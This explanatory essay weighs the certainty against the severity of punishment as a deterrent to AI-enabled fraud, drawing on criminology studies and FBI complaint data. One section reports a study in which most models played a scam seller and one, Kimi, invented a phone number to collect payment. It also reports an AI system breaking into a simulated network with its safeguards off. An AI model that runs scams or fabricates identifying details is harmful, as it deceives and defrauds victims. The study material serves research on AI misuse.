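# Certainty of punishment as a deterrent to AI-enabled fraud

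## The crimes, what AI changes, and what certainty of punishment means

AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which an AI system writes the messages, clones a voice or a face, or runs the conversation with the victim. The term often also covers extortion with fabricated images and computer intrusion in which AI does some or most of the technical work. Governments can try to reduce these crimes by catching more offenders or by lengthening the sentences of those they already catch. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a bulletin from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, reports that the chance of getting caught deters crime in general far more than the punishment does. But an offender who works from another country behind a synthetic voice is in a different position from a burglar, and how far the finding applies to AI-enabled fraud depends partly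 on how AI changes the offender's costs and risk of being caught.

### What AI changes for the offender

In a "grandparent scam," a caller might tell an elderly woman that her grandson has crashed a car and needs bail money at once. The caller used to have to explain away an unfamiliar voice, but software can now imitate the grandson's. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to such distress calls in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

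Most of the cost of fraud at scale has been labour, because somebody has to talk to each prospect, including the many who will never pay. The criminal enterprises behind the big cryptocurrency investment scams in Southeast Asia force victims of human trafficking to do this work. AI takes it over, and the FBI describes investment scammers who quickly generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to the person reading it. Offenders no longer need to write the victim's language well or be persuasive on the telephone. Victims also have less to tell the police, since the accent, the face and the turns of phrase all came from software.

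Deepfake extortion means demanding money or images by threatening to publish fabricated pictures, audio or video of the victim. An offender might take a student's holiday photograph from social media, use an image generator to make a nude from it, and threaten to send the result to her classmates unless she pays. In the older crime of sextortion, the offender usually has to pose as a friend or admirer until the victim sends a real picture. An offender who fabricates the picture can skip that step, so each attempt takes little more work than making an image, and he avoids a long acquaintance in which he might give himself away. Anyone with a photograph online becomes a possible target. The FBI notes that shame already keeps many sextortion victims from reporting, and a fake that looks real may well have the same effect.

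The largest change AI makes to intrusion is in the skill it requires. In a ransomware attack, for example, an offender gets into a manufacturer's network, encrypts the files and demands payment to unlock them. Doing this against a well-run network has required people who can find a weakness, move from machine to machine and build tools on the way. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into a simulated company network at a median cost of $168. No human helped, and the network's builders had not deliberately left a way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

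A criminal cannot switch off the safeguards on OpenAI's servers, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model, nobody controls access to it, and its safeguards are easy to get round. AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI cautioned that this gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. If they do, an intruder could try many companies where he once picked a few. AI probably does less to protect an intruder's anonymity than a fraudster's, because the victim of an intrusion never hears the intruder's voice anyway.

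### A test with an advance-fee scam

Researchers can measure how cheap talking to victims has become. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested whether hosted models, which companies run on their own servers and rent out, will conduct a scam common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace. A seller lists an item for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance through a payment app, and never delivers.

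Squire gave ten models plain instructions to play the seller of a free patio set, get the buyer to send $70, or $35 now and $35 on delivery if the buyer balked, and discourage pickup. The instructions did not include the word "scam" or any trick for evading safeguards. The same model played the buyer, who had one of four characters ranging from credulous to guarded. Each model held 30 conversations with each character, for a total of 1,200.

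The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the conversations, or 61 percent, typically by the third turn. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation. xAI's Grok refused all 120 times, and Meta's Muse dropped the role in 55 conversations to warn the buyer. Some other models didn't refuse but protected the buyer by agreeing to take payment only on delivery. In 472 conversations the model playing the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and in 133 of those the buyer paid anyway.

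Three of the four characters paid in 87 to 92 percent of the conversations where the model complied. The fourth, a guarded buyer, paid in 21 percent. This buyer wanted a phone number, a full name or some other sign of a person who could be traced, which a detective would also want. The most willing models invented such details. Moonshot's Kimi made up a phone number in 16 conversations with the guarded buyer and collected the money in all 16.

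Running both sides of every conversation cost $18.12, about 2.5 cents per payment. Squire reasons that such a scheme makes money only if tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) are very cheap, most conversations are with people who will pay, or the takings are large enough to cover the conversations that fail. Cheap tokens are now the main reason such a scheme can make money. If a conversation costs *c*, the fee is *F*, and a share *p* of the people contacted pay, the average profit per conversation is *pF − c*, and the scammer breaks even at *p = c/F*. At Squire's average cost of about 1.5 cents per conversation and a fee of $35, one payment in roughly 2,300 conversations covers the cost of the models.

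The 61 percent figure is not a reliable forecast of how real people would behave. The buyers were models that had been told to want the furniture and knew they were in a simulation. Each model also played both buyer and seller, so the result could reflect gullible buyers rather than skilful sellers. The cost figures are more reliable, and the break-even point is so low that the scam would still cover its model costs if people were vastly harder to fool than Squire's buyers. But Squire left out the costs of the marketplace listing, an account that can survive content moderation, and a way to move the money. A scammer using AI would still need all three, and each can leave records that can be traced to a person.

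### How much of it reaches the authorities

The Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2 percent) mentioned AI, and they accounted for about $893 million (4.3 percent) of the losses. The average loss in a complaint mentioning AI was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average, mainly because of investment scams.

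| Type of complaint, 2025 | All complaints | Mentioning AI | All losses | Losses where AI is mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20,877m | $893m |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8,649m | $632m |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3,047m | $30m |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | $929m | $19m |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | $122m | $3m |
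| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | $32m | none reported |

The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related when the information in it refers to AI, so these figures depend on what victims noticed, and most victims can't tell whether AI was used. A short, casual message from a model looks like one from a person. A company that finds its files encrypted cannot tell from the ransom note whether the intruders used a model to find a way in, so the 16 ransomware complaints are almost no evidence of how often intruders use AI. The figures can also include fraud committed without AI. A complaint about a bogus "AI trading" platform would meet the definition even if people had written the whole pitch.

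AI-related investment losses were $632 million, compared with more than $8 billion in investment losses overall. The FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That is plausible, but some of those scams may have used no AI at all, and the gap does not show how many. Deepfake extortion has no category of its own, so the closest available count is the 1,764 extortion complaints that mention AI.

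The chance that an offence is punished is the number of punished offences divided by the total number of offences. Nobody has a good figure for the total number of AI-enabled frauds, so estimates have to rely on data for online crime as a whole.

### Certainty, severity and celerity

Deterrence is the prevention of crime through fear of punishment. Much of its vocabulary goes back to the eighteenth-century Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria, who held in *Of Crimes and Punishments* that "Crimes are more effectually prevented by the certainty than the severity of punishment." Certainty is the probability that an offence leads to a penalty, though most modern evidence concerns only the first step, getting caught. Severity is how heavy the penalty is, such as the length of a prison term. Beccaria argued that people fear even a small punishment when they cannot avoid it, but that hope of escape weakens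 their fear of a large one. He therefore wanted vigilant magistrates and mild laws.

Beccaria also wanted punishment to come quickly so that people would connect it with the crime, according to *Cesare Beccaria Was a Trail Blazer on Capital Punishment*. Criminologists call this speed celerity, and a literature review by the research firm NSI (2024) ranks it behind certainty and ahead of severity. An online fraudster who is tried three years after the offence may have talked to many more potential victims by then.

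The profit formula from the patio-furniture scam can be extended to include punishment. If *q* is the chance that one conversation ends in a penalty and *S* is the offender's loss from that penalty, the average return becomes *pF − c − qS*. AI has pushed *c* towards zero, so apart from the cost of accounts and money transfers, *qS* is the main deduction left. In this formula, doubling *q* has the same effect as doubling *S*. If certainty outweighs severity in practice, then offenders do not simply multiply the two, and doubling the maximum sentence will deter less fraud than the formula implies.

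AI may also lower *q* without making offenders harder to identify. If the police can solve only so many cases a year and the number of offences doubles, the chance of punishment per offence falls by half. But an offender who targets more people also takes on more risk, because each extra victim may complain, and investigators can link complaints that would be useless on their own. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether anyone links them.

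All of this concerns the actual risk, but a person deciding whether to commit a crime has only an impression of it. Beccaria observed that people commonly see the punishment for a great crime as "remote and improbable". An arrest that no other offender hears about raises the actual risk but not the perceived risk, while a warning message on a screen may do the opposite. Since only perceived risk can deter, the National Institute of Justice says police deter crime by strengthening offenders' perception that they will be caught.

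Arrests can also reduce crime through incapacitation, meaning that offenders cannot commit crimes they would otherwise have committed because they are locked up. This works even on people who never considered the risk of punishment. When fraud falls after the police break up a gang, the cause may be the absence of its members, fear among their competitors, or both, and the drop alone is not enough to tell which. Fear can also lead active offenders to commit fewer, shorter or less serious offences to lower their risk, which is called restrictive deterrence. For example, a scammer may stop approaching victims in countries with energetic police forces. If he approaches the same number of people elsewhere, however, the crime has only moved, which criminologists call displacement.

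Between an offence and its penalty lies the enforcement chain. Someone reports the crime, investigators identify a suspect, police make an arrest, a prosecutor brings charges, a court convicts, and a judge passes sentence. Certainty of punishment is the product of the chances at each step, each taken on the condition that the case got through the step before:

*P(punishment) = P(report) × P(identification) × P(arrest) × P(prosecution) × P(conviction) × P(sentence)*

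However much a government spends on a step that nearly always succeeds, it can raise the overall probability of punishment only slightly, whereas a step that nearly always fails can improve many times over and raise that probability in proportion. Longer sentences are not part of this calculation. Better detective work does not help in a case that nobody reports, and a buyer who has lost $35 on patio furniture may well decide that a complaint is not worth the trouble.

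## Evidence that a higher chance of being caught deters crime

Most economic research on deterrence starts from a model that the American economist Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker treated a crime as a choice in which a person weighs what he stands to gain against what he stands to lose. If *b* is the gain from an offence, *p* the chance of punishment (which the patio-furniture formula called *q*) and *s* the cost of the punishment to the offender, the offence pays when

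*b > p × s*

Suppose a fraud brings in $800, the offender has a 1 percent chance of being punished, and he considers the punishment equivalent to losing $50,000. His expected loss is $500, so the fraud is worth committing. Doubling either the chance of punishment or the penalty raises the expected loss to $1,000, so it no longer is. The two changes deter a risk-neutral offender equally, because he cares only about the average outcome.

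Other offenders may not be indifferent. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, set out the model in terms of utility, the value that a person places on an outcome. He commits the crime if

*p × U(crime, punished) + (1 − p) × U(crime, unpunished) > U(no crime)*

A risk-averse person fears a 1% chance of ten years in prison more than a 10% chance of one year, though the average sentence is the same. Such a person responds more to severity than to certainty, while a person who enjoys risk responds more to certainty. Becker assumed risk aversion when he concluded that the best policy combines a low chance of punishment with long sentences, which also saves money on police.

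That is nearly the opposite of what Beccaria recommended, and the evidence since then has mostly supported him. Offenders may like risk, but there are at least three other explanations.

### Why certainty can outweigh severity

Lengthening a sentence adds years at its end, which matter little to an offender who cares little about the future. If he values each year 20 percent less than the year before, a five-year sentence is equivalent to 3.4 years at full value, and a ten-year sentence to 4.5. Doubling the sentence therefore increases the penalty he perceives by only about a third, while doubling the chance of punishment doubles his expected loss. Durlauf and Nagin cite psychological research that links crime to impulsiveness, so many offenders may discount the future more steeply than this. Someone who runs a fraud as a business is probably more patient, so the argument applies less to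 him.

Offenders also suffer much of their punishment before sentencing. Nagin (2017), in *Deterrence*, points to the censure of family and friends and the loss of social and economic standing, which can follow from the arrest alone. If this stigma makes up half of *s*, doubling the prison term raises *s* by only 50%, while doubling the chance of arrest doubles the expected punishment from both stigma and prison.

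Offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes, which the National Institute of Justice gives as one reason harsher penalties deter so little. If a legislature doubled the maximum sentence for fraud, many fraudsters might not know about it.

Offenders don't know the true chance of being caught. Durlauf and Nagin report that most people overestimate it, and that they revise their estimates after committing a crime, depending on whether they are caught. In general experiments on risk, many people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, and their beliefs shift most when the true probability is close to zero or one. If offenders think this way, a small increase in a very low chance of arrest could seem larger to them than it is. But in 2009 Durlauf and Nagin knew of no body of research that had tested this on people close to committing a crime.

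### Arrest, as distinct from what follows

Nagin's several reviews of the deterrence literature led him to narrow Beccaria's principle. He found that almost all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the chance of being caught, and very little concerns the chance that an arrested person is charged, convicted or sent to prison. Durlauf and Nagin mention a few studies from the 1970s on the risk of conviction, but these compared places at a single point in time and did not account for the possibility that crime also affects conviction rates.

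A 10 percent improvement at any step in the enforcement chain raises the overall chance of punishment equally, but it may not deter the same amount of crime at each step. An arrest brings stigma and shock even if the case later fails, while people outside the courts may not notice a higher conviction rate. Nagin therefore does not treat the evidence on certainty as support for laws that make prison mandatory after arrest.

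To deter fraud, an arrest has to lead to something unpleasant. Nagin describes a randomised trial with people who had failed to pay court-ordered fines. The imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay. The researchers called this result "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin remarks that they did not call it a miracle of certainty. Fraudsters who learned that arrests led to no punishment would presumably fear only the stigma.

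### What changes in police numbers have shown

The first statistical studies, in the 1960s and 1970s, measured certainty of punishment as the number of prison admissions divided by the number of reported crimes. States where this ratio was high had less crime. But bad record-keeping can produce the same pattern, as Durlauf and Nagin explain. If two states each have 1,000 burglaries and send 50 burglars to prison, but one records every burglary and the other records only 500, the second will seem to have half the crime and twice the certainty (10 percent against 5). Comparing countries by their counts of AI-enabled fraud would risk the same error.

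Crime can also affect policing. A city with a lot of crime may hire more police, which makes police look useless or even harmful in a simple comparison. Later researchers looked for changes in policing that had nothing to do with crime. In Washington, for example, the police put more officers on the streets whenever the terrorism alert level rose, as it did four times between March 2002 and July 2003. Crime fell on high-alert days. The economists Klick and Tabarrok estimated an elasticity of −0.3, meaning that 1 percent more police presence went with 0.3 percent less crime. Their estimate relies on anecdotal reports that police presence rose by half. Evans and Owens used federal grants for hiring officers and found an elasticity of −0.99 for violent crime and −0.26 for property crime. Durlauf and Nagin take about −0.3 as typical for crime as a whole.

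Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed two decades of economic research in *Criminal Deterrence* and called the evidence for deterrence mixed. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to good legitimate jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. In their own study, they argued that inaccurate counts of police officers had been the main obstacle to measuring the effect of police on crime. After correcting for this in data on medium and large American cities from 1960 to 2010, they estimated the elasticity of crime with respect to police at about −0.5, with each crime weighted by its cost to society. They too found a larger effect on violent crime than on property crime, which is more similar to fraud.

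These figures relate crime to the number of officers, not to the chance of being caught, and another officer may raise that chance only slightly. If 10 percent more police raised the chance of arrest by 2 percent and cut crime by 5 percent, the elasticity of crime with respect to the chance of arrest would be −2.5. Some of the effect may also be incapacitation, because more police can put more offenders in jail. To isolate deterrence, researchers need a change that makes particular people easier to catch, and those people must know about it.

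### The Danish DNA database

Denmark made such a change in 2005, when it expanded its DNA database. Since 2000 the database had held profiles of suspects and traces from crime scenes, so a computer could match a trace to someone nobody had suspected of that crime. At first the police could add people only for a few grave offences, such as murder, rape and robbery, and only when DNA was essential to the case. From May 2005 they could add anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum of 18 months in prison or more, including burglary and simple assault. They could also take the sample themselves instead of calling in medical staff. The share of charged men added to the database rose from 4 percent in May to almost 40 percent in October.

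In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021) used this jump to study 38,674 men aged 18 to 30, who had received 66,911 charges in the two years on either side of the reform. They left out the summer of 2005, when officers were on holiday and some sampling kits had not arrived. They compared men charged before the reform with men charged after it, since whether a man was charged in the spring or the autumn of 2005 was close to random. Comparing registered with unregistered men would have been misleading, because the police had chosen whom to register.

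The reform raised the chance of registration by about 35 percentage points, so it didn't change whether most of the men charged after it were registered. Dividing the average difference between the two groups by 0.35 gives the effect on men who were registered only because of the reform. The share convicted of a new crime within a year fell by about 2.3 percentage points across the whole group, which implies a drop of 6.5 points among these men. Before the reform that share was 15.3 percent, so registration reduced reoffending, as measured by convictions, by 42 percent in the first year.

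The effect on whether a man was convicted again faded with time. Over two years the drop was 7.5 percentage points from 29.8 percent, or about a quarter. Over three years it was 4.7 points from 37.5 percent, or about an eighth, and was only marginally significant. Part of the fading may be an artefact, since men who escaped registration the first time could enter the database if the police charged them again. The total number of convictions was still about a fifth lower after three years. The proportional fall in the first year was larger for first-time offenders, at 71 percent, than for men with earlier charges, at 30 percent.

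Several checks support the result. When Anker and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened in other years, they found no significant effects. As expected, registration had no apparent effect on charges that came before it. Reoffending fell more among offenders in the crime categories where registration became most common. Adjusting for time in prison changed the findings little, which is evidence against incapacitation as the explanation.

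### Separating deterrence from detection

The effect of a DNA database on crime is hard to measure because a crime appears in a man's record only if the police solve it, and the database helps them solve more. Adding a man to the database could reduce the number of crimes he commits while raising the share that appears in his record. The fall in convictions would then understate the fall in crime.

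Anker and colleagues separated deterrence from detection by using the delay at the forensic laboratory, which took up to four weeks to process 95 percent of samples. If the police charged a man within three weeks of an offence, a database match was very unlikely to have led them to him, so a fall in these charges must come from deterrence. Charges filed after three weeks reflect both deterrence and detection.

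Convictions from fast charges fell by 43 percent in the first year, while those from slow charges hardly changed. Assuming registration deterred both kinds of crime equally, convictions from slow charges would have fallen by the same proportion if DNA matches had not produced new ones. The gap between the two changes measures the detection effect.

The estimates over three years are as follows. Without registration, a man would have committed about 1.633 crimes, of which the police would have solved 39.9 percent. Registration prevented 0.523 of these crimes, or 32 percent. It also led the police to solve 0.077 more crimes per man than they otherwise would have. Relative to the original number of crimes, that raised the detection rate by 4.7 points, or 11.8 percent. The elasticity is the first percentage divided by the second:

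*−32 / 11.8 ≈ −2.7*

A 1 percent rise in the chance of detection was associated with a 2.7 percent fall in crime. As Anker and colleagues would expect, this is larger than the falls Chalfin and McCrary estimated for a 1 percent rise in police numbers, which were 0.67 percent for murder, 0.56 percent for robbery and 0.23 percent for burglary.

The elasticity of −2.7 is less certain than the finding that registration deterred crime. It depends partly on the choice of denominator. Registered men still committed about 1.11 crimes each, and the 0.077 extra solved crimes were among those. With 1.11 as the denominator, the detection rate rose by about 17 percent and the elasticity is about −1.8. The method also assumes that registration deters quickly solved and slowly solved crimes equally. Anker and colleagues calculate that if the two effects differed by 20 percent, the elasticity would be −2.4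 or −2.9. For property crime alone they report −3.2, but the estimated increase in detection used to calculate it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The men's perception of their risk may matter more than any of this. They knew they were in the database because they had given the sample, but they could not know how much it raised their chance of being caught. If television crime dramas had persuaded them that DNA solves every crime, they were responding to a perceived increase much larger than 12 or 17 percent. The elasticity for the perceived chance of being caught would then be smaller in magnitude than −2.7, and the effect might fade as offenders learned the actual risk.

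### Less crime and fewer prisoners

More arrests might be expected to fill the prisons. Whether they do depends on the elasticity. In Durlauf and Nagin's model, the imprisonment rate is the crime rate times the chance of punishment times the length of the sentence:

*I = C × p × L*

If the chance of being caught rises by 10 percent and crime falls by less than 10 percent (an elasticity between 0 and −1), the prison population grows. It shrinks if crime falls by appreciably more than 10 percent (an elasticity below −1), because police are then catching a larger share of a much smaller number of offenders.

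The Danish elasticity of −2.7 is well beyond that threshold. A 10 percent rise in *p* multiplies crime by 1.1^−2.7, or 0.77, so crime falls by about 23 percent. The prison population falls by about 15 percent, to 1.1 × 0.77 ≈ 0.85 of its previous size. With an elasticity of −1.8, crime would fall by 16 percent and the prison population by 7 percent. With an elasticity of −0.5, crime would fall by about 5 percent, but the prison population would rise by about 5 percent.

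This is an illustration, not a forecast for Denmark or anywhere else. It assumes that sentences stay the same, that everyone responds as the registered men did, and that enough time has passed for those already in prison to leave. But it shows why Durlauf and Nagin (2011), in *Imprisonment and Crime*, could ask whether a government might reduce crime, imprisonment and prison costs together by relying on the certainty of punishment rather than its severity. Longer sentences could in principle do the same, since *L* enters the formula in the same way as *p*, but only if crime responds to them just as strongly.

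### From street patrols to online fraud

Most of the police research concerns officers on the street, who have two roles. In *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, Nagin, Solow and Lum (2015) call police sentinels when their presence protects a place, and apprehension agents when they pursue someone after a crime. Sentinels can prevent a crime without arresting anyone, as when a man who plans to rob a liquor store sees a police car parked outside and goes home. The best evidence for deterrence comes from the sentinel role. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled patrols at high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent.

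There is much less evidence that arrests deter other offenders. Nagin and colleagues found only a few suggestive studies. Sending officers faster to emergency calls did not lead to more arrests, perhaps because most people call well after the offender has left. Nagin and colleagues also doubted that better investigation would make much difference, since the police solve most crimes by catching the offender at the scene or through an eyewitness. Online fraud has no scene where an officer can catch the offender, and victims are of little use as eyewitnesses if the voice and face are synthetic.

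A wartime episode provides similar evidence. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected, according to the criminologist Johannes Andenaes, whose account Nagin retells. Fraudsters had apparently never worried much about police on patrol, but the episode doesn't show whether they worried about detectives.

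Online fraud has no close counterpart to police patrol. A bank that delays a suspicious transfer protects the victim's money but doesn't put the offender in much danger. A robber who fails in front of a police officer may go to jail, while a scammer whose conversation fails loses about a cent and a half at Squire's prices and can start another. Warning messages aimed at online offenders are perhaps the closest equivalent to a visible officer, and researchers have tested those in separate experiments.

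The two roles also make it harder to use the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve, as a measure of risk. Nagin and colleagues show this with a model in which each criminal opportunity has its own chance of arrest and offenders take only those where that chance is below a certain threshold. In one version, the threshold is 40 percent, offenders take 6.4 percent of all opportunities, and the police clear 30 percent of the resulting crimes. If the police then protect every target with a 30 to 40 percent chance of arrest well enough that offenders avoid it, crime falls by more than half, to 2.7 percent of opportunities. The clearance rate also falls, to 22.5 percent, because the remaining crimes are those least likely to lead to arrest. The clearance rate for online fraud could likewise be low even if fraudsters avoid some well-protected targets, since those targets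 would not appear in the figures.

DNA registration seems a better model for AI-enabled fraud than police patrols. It raised the chance that traces left by registered men would lead back to them, without putting more officers on their streets. Investigators would want the same effect from tools that trace a scam call, an account or a payment. The comparison holds best for repeat offenders, such as a fraudster who uses AI to run thousands of conversations.

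The comparison with DNA is weaker for the trace itself, because online traces are easier to avoid or disguise. People shed skin cells all the time, and a burglar would have to bleach the room to remove them. A fraudster can rent an account, route a call through another country or have a model invent a telephone number, as Moonshot's Kimi did in Squire's experiment. This makes online traces more like fingerprints, which a burglar can prevent by wearing gloves. Anker and colleagues observe that offenders frequently leave fingerprints anyway, so carelessness will probably expose some fraudsters too. But a professional operation can build precautions into its software once and apply them to every call.

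A DNA match also identified someone the Danish police could arrest. The study covered only residents of Denmark, all of whom the police had already charged with something. A tracing tool may lead only to a stolen identity, or to a real person in a country that will not arrest him. In those cases, better identification barely raises the chance of punishment.

The starting chance of being caught also differs. Anker and colleagues estimated their elasticity from crimes of which the police already solved about 40 percent, and in calculating that rate they left out types of crime, such as bicycle theft, that the police solve less than 10 percent of the time. If online fraud is solved as rarely as bicycle theft, we can't use their estimate of −2.7 to predict how it would respond. Suppose one fraud in a thousand led to punishment and better tracing raised this to one in a hundred. Applying the Danish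 elasticity would predict a 99.8 percent fall in fraud. That prediction is not credible, because each attempt would still have a 99 percent chance of going unpunished. A 10 percent rise, from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000, would probably go unnoticed.

Anker and colleagues warn against extending their results to the whole population. Their subjects were young men, nearly half of them out of work, and most of the effect came from those under 24. These men also learned of the higher risk directly, when a police officer took a sample from them. Someone who has never been arrested gets no such notice when a telephone company or a bank improves its tracing.

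## What longer sentences add

Crime statistics combine the deterrent effect of longer sentences with the effect of incapacitation, so researchers who want to measure deterrence alone compare people who are free but would face different penalties for the same new crime. Two studies did this, one in California and one in Italy, and the Italian estimate is about six times as large as the Californian one.

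### Three strikes in California

California's three-strikes law of 1994 counts each conviction for a serious or violent felony as a strike. One strike doubles the sentence for the next felony. Two strikes triple it or raise it to 25 years to life, whichever is longer. Until 2012, this applied even if the new felony was minor.

The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people with two strikes to people who were tried for a second strikeable offence but convicted of a lesser one. They treated this difference in convictions as close to random because it depended partly on prosecutors' and judges' discretion. Nagin reports that, after release, the people with two strikes had arrest rates about 20 percent lower. Helland and Tabarrok attributed this to the threat of a third strike, but calculated that imprisoning someone for 25 years or more probably cost far more than the prevented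 crime would have.

Roodman (2017), in *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, converted the result into an elasticity of arrests with respect to sentence length of −0.12. After reanalysing the data, Roodman came to doubt even that estimate. People with two strikes had fewer earlier arrests than the comparison group (an average of 7.57, against 8.53), and the difference in later arrests was largely confined to drug crimes. The threat of life in prison apparently deterred drug dealing but not theft or violence, which is hard to explain unless the two groups differed from the start.

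Other American studies also found that harsher penalties had little deterrent effect. Lee and McCrary looked for a drop in arrests in Florida at age 18, when adult penalties begin, and found almost none. Hjalmarsson found that young men's estimate of the chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they became subject to adult penalties, but found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

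### The Italian pardon

In July 2006 the Italian parliament passed a pardon that took three years off most prisoners' sentences to relieve overcrowding, and about 22,000 people left prison on 1 August. Anyone who committed a new crime within five years and was sentenced to more than two years for it would also have to serve the time taken off their old sentence.

*The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) used this condition as a natural experiment. Suppose two men had the same original sentence, but one entered prison a year earlier and so had one year left instead of two. If both later commit a robbery that carries ten years, the man who entered earlier faces 11 years and the other faces 12. The gap depends only on when they entered prison, which is close to random.

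The study followed 20,950 people for seven months, during which 11.5 percent went back to prison. Each additional month of suspended sentence lowered that chance by 0.16 percentage points. To calculate an elasticity, Drago and colleagues took the expected penalty for a new crime to be the average original sentence plus the average suspended part, or 39 + 14.5 = 53.5 months:

*−0.16 × 53.5 / 11.5 ≈ −0.74*

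This elasticity depends on the length of the follow-up. Drago and colleagues put the reoffending rate after a full year at 18 to 20 percent. If each month of suspended sentence still lowered that rate by 0.16 percentage points, the elasticity would be only −0.43 to −0.47.

People with more time suspended had also served less of their sentence, so they may have reoffended less because they had spent less time in bad prisons. Roodman raises this possibility but thinks deterrence is the more likely explanation. Italy's prisons filled up again within a couple of years, yet crime settled below its level before the pardon, which would be surprising if time inside greatly increased crime. Drago and colleagues cite research from the US state of Georgia in which more time served reduced reoffending. If that was also true in Italy, their estimate of deterrence is too low.

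Roodman suggests that the effect was so much larger than in California because the threat was personal and dramatic. The state had freed these people early and told them that they would have to serve the remaining time if they reoffended. Like the Danish men who gave DNA samples, they learned of the risk directly.

The Italian sentences were also much shorter. For an offender who discounts the future by 20 percent a year, an extra year added to a four-year sentence counts as about five months, and one added to a 25-year sentence counts as less than two days. The Italian data fit this pattern, since people whose original sentences exceeded 69 months responded very little. Drago and colleagues read this as a sign that the more dangerous prisoners were not deterred, which is also possible. They caution that the results may not apply to people who have never been to prison.

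Even an elasticity of −0.74 is much weaker than the −2.7 that Anker and colleagues estimated for the chance of detection in Denmark, although the two studies covered different people and periods. Longer sentences would reduce the prison population only if the elasticity were stronger than −1. At −0.74, sentences that are 10 percent longer would cut crime by about 7 percent but eventually raise the prison population by 2.5 percent. At the Californian estimate of −0.12, crime would fall by about 1 percent and the prison population would grow by 9 percent.

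### An arrest that leads to nothing

Some scholars object that this research undervalues severity, because an arrest deters nobody if no penalty follows. Ernest van den Haag wrote in 1975 that "neither certainty nor severity of punishment can substitute for the other". Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, quote this and add a statistical argument based on Becker's model, which multiplies the chances of arrest and conviction by the sentence. If any of the three is zero, the expected penalty is zero.

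Many researchers added arrest rates, conviction rates and sentence lengths as separate terms in their equations, which assumes that a long sentence can deter even where the police never arrest anyone. Mendes and McDonald reviewed 39 analyses and found that nearly all of those that added the terms showed no effect of severity. Among those that multiplied them, 15 showed an effect and nine did not. Mendes and McDonald then reanalysed 1970 data from about 30 US states and found less robbery, burglary and larceny (theft without force or a break-in) where offenders could expect more prison time per offence.

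But expected prison time per offence rises whenever convictions rise, so it would be linked to lower crime even if offenders cared only about getting caught. When Mendes and McDonald gave each component its own weight, longer sentences were associated with fewer robberies and burglaries but had no visible effect on larceny, the closest of the three to fraud.

In a later paper, *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, Mendes argues that certainty may appear to matter more than severity only because of the equations used. She cites the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why it should matter whether a criminal faces a 1-in-100 chance of one year in prison or a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten. Both average about three and a half days in prison per offence, but an offender who is impatient or fears the stigma of arrest would dread the first more. Mendes's criticism also does not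 apply to the Danish study, which did not use equations of this kind.

Nagin agrees that certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows, but says that nobody proposes to abolish prison for serious crime. The practical question is what happens if sentences become somewhat longer or shorter than they are now. Nagin illustrates this with two curves relating crime to sentence length. The curves meet at no sentence and again at today's sentence, so the existing penalty prevents the same number of crimes on both. Beyond today's sentence, one curve keeps falling steadily while the other is nearly flat. Nagin thinks the evidence fits the flatter curve. The National Institute of Justice likewise reports that short to moderate sentences may deter, but that lengthening already long ones achieves little. So even if Van den Haag is right about a penalty of zero, it doesn't follow that 30 years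 deters more fraud than 20.

### Heavier penalties for AI-enabled fraud

The *AI Fraud Deterrence Act*, a bill that US Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in November 2025, would raise the maximum fines for fraud committed with AI but would not lengthen prison terms. The maximum fine for mail or wire fraud would be $1 million. The existing maximum is $250,000 in ordinary cases, according to FedScoop, which covered a 2024 version of the bill. For bank fraud, the maximum would rise from $1 million to $2 million. The prison terms of 20 and 30 years that the bill specifies are already the maximums for these frauds.

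The bill was still in the House Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Fraud Deterrence Act*, so it has no effect to measure yet. There is little reason to expect a large effect. A bigger fine matters little to an offender who has spent the money or hidden it abroad. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the offender used AI, and victims often cannot tell whether that happened. The bill's findings mention callers who imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice, but nothing in the bill would help investigators find such callers.

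A later bill, the *AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026), would instead prohibit certain digital impersonations of real or imaginary people, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). In a press release, the office of Congressman Vern Buchanan, one of the sponsors, promises that anyone who uses AI to defraud Americans "will be prosecuted". But a new offence cannot make prosecution certain unless the police can identify the offenders.

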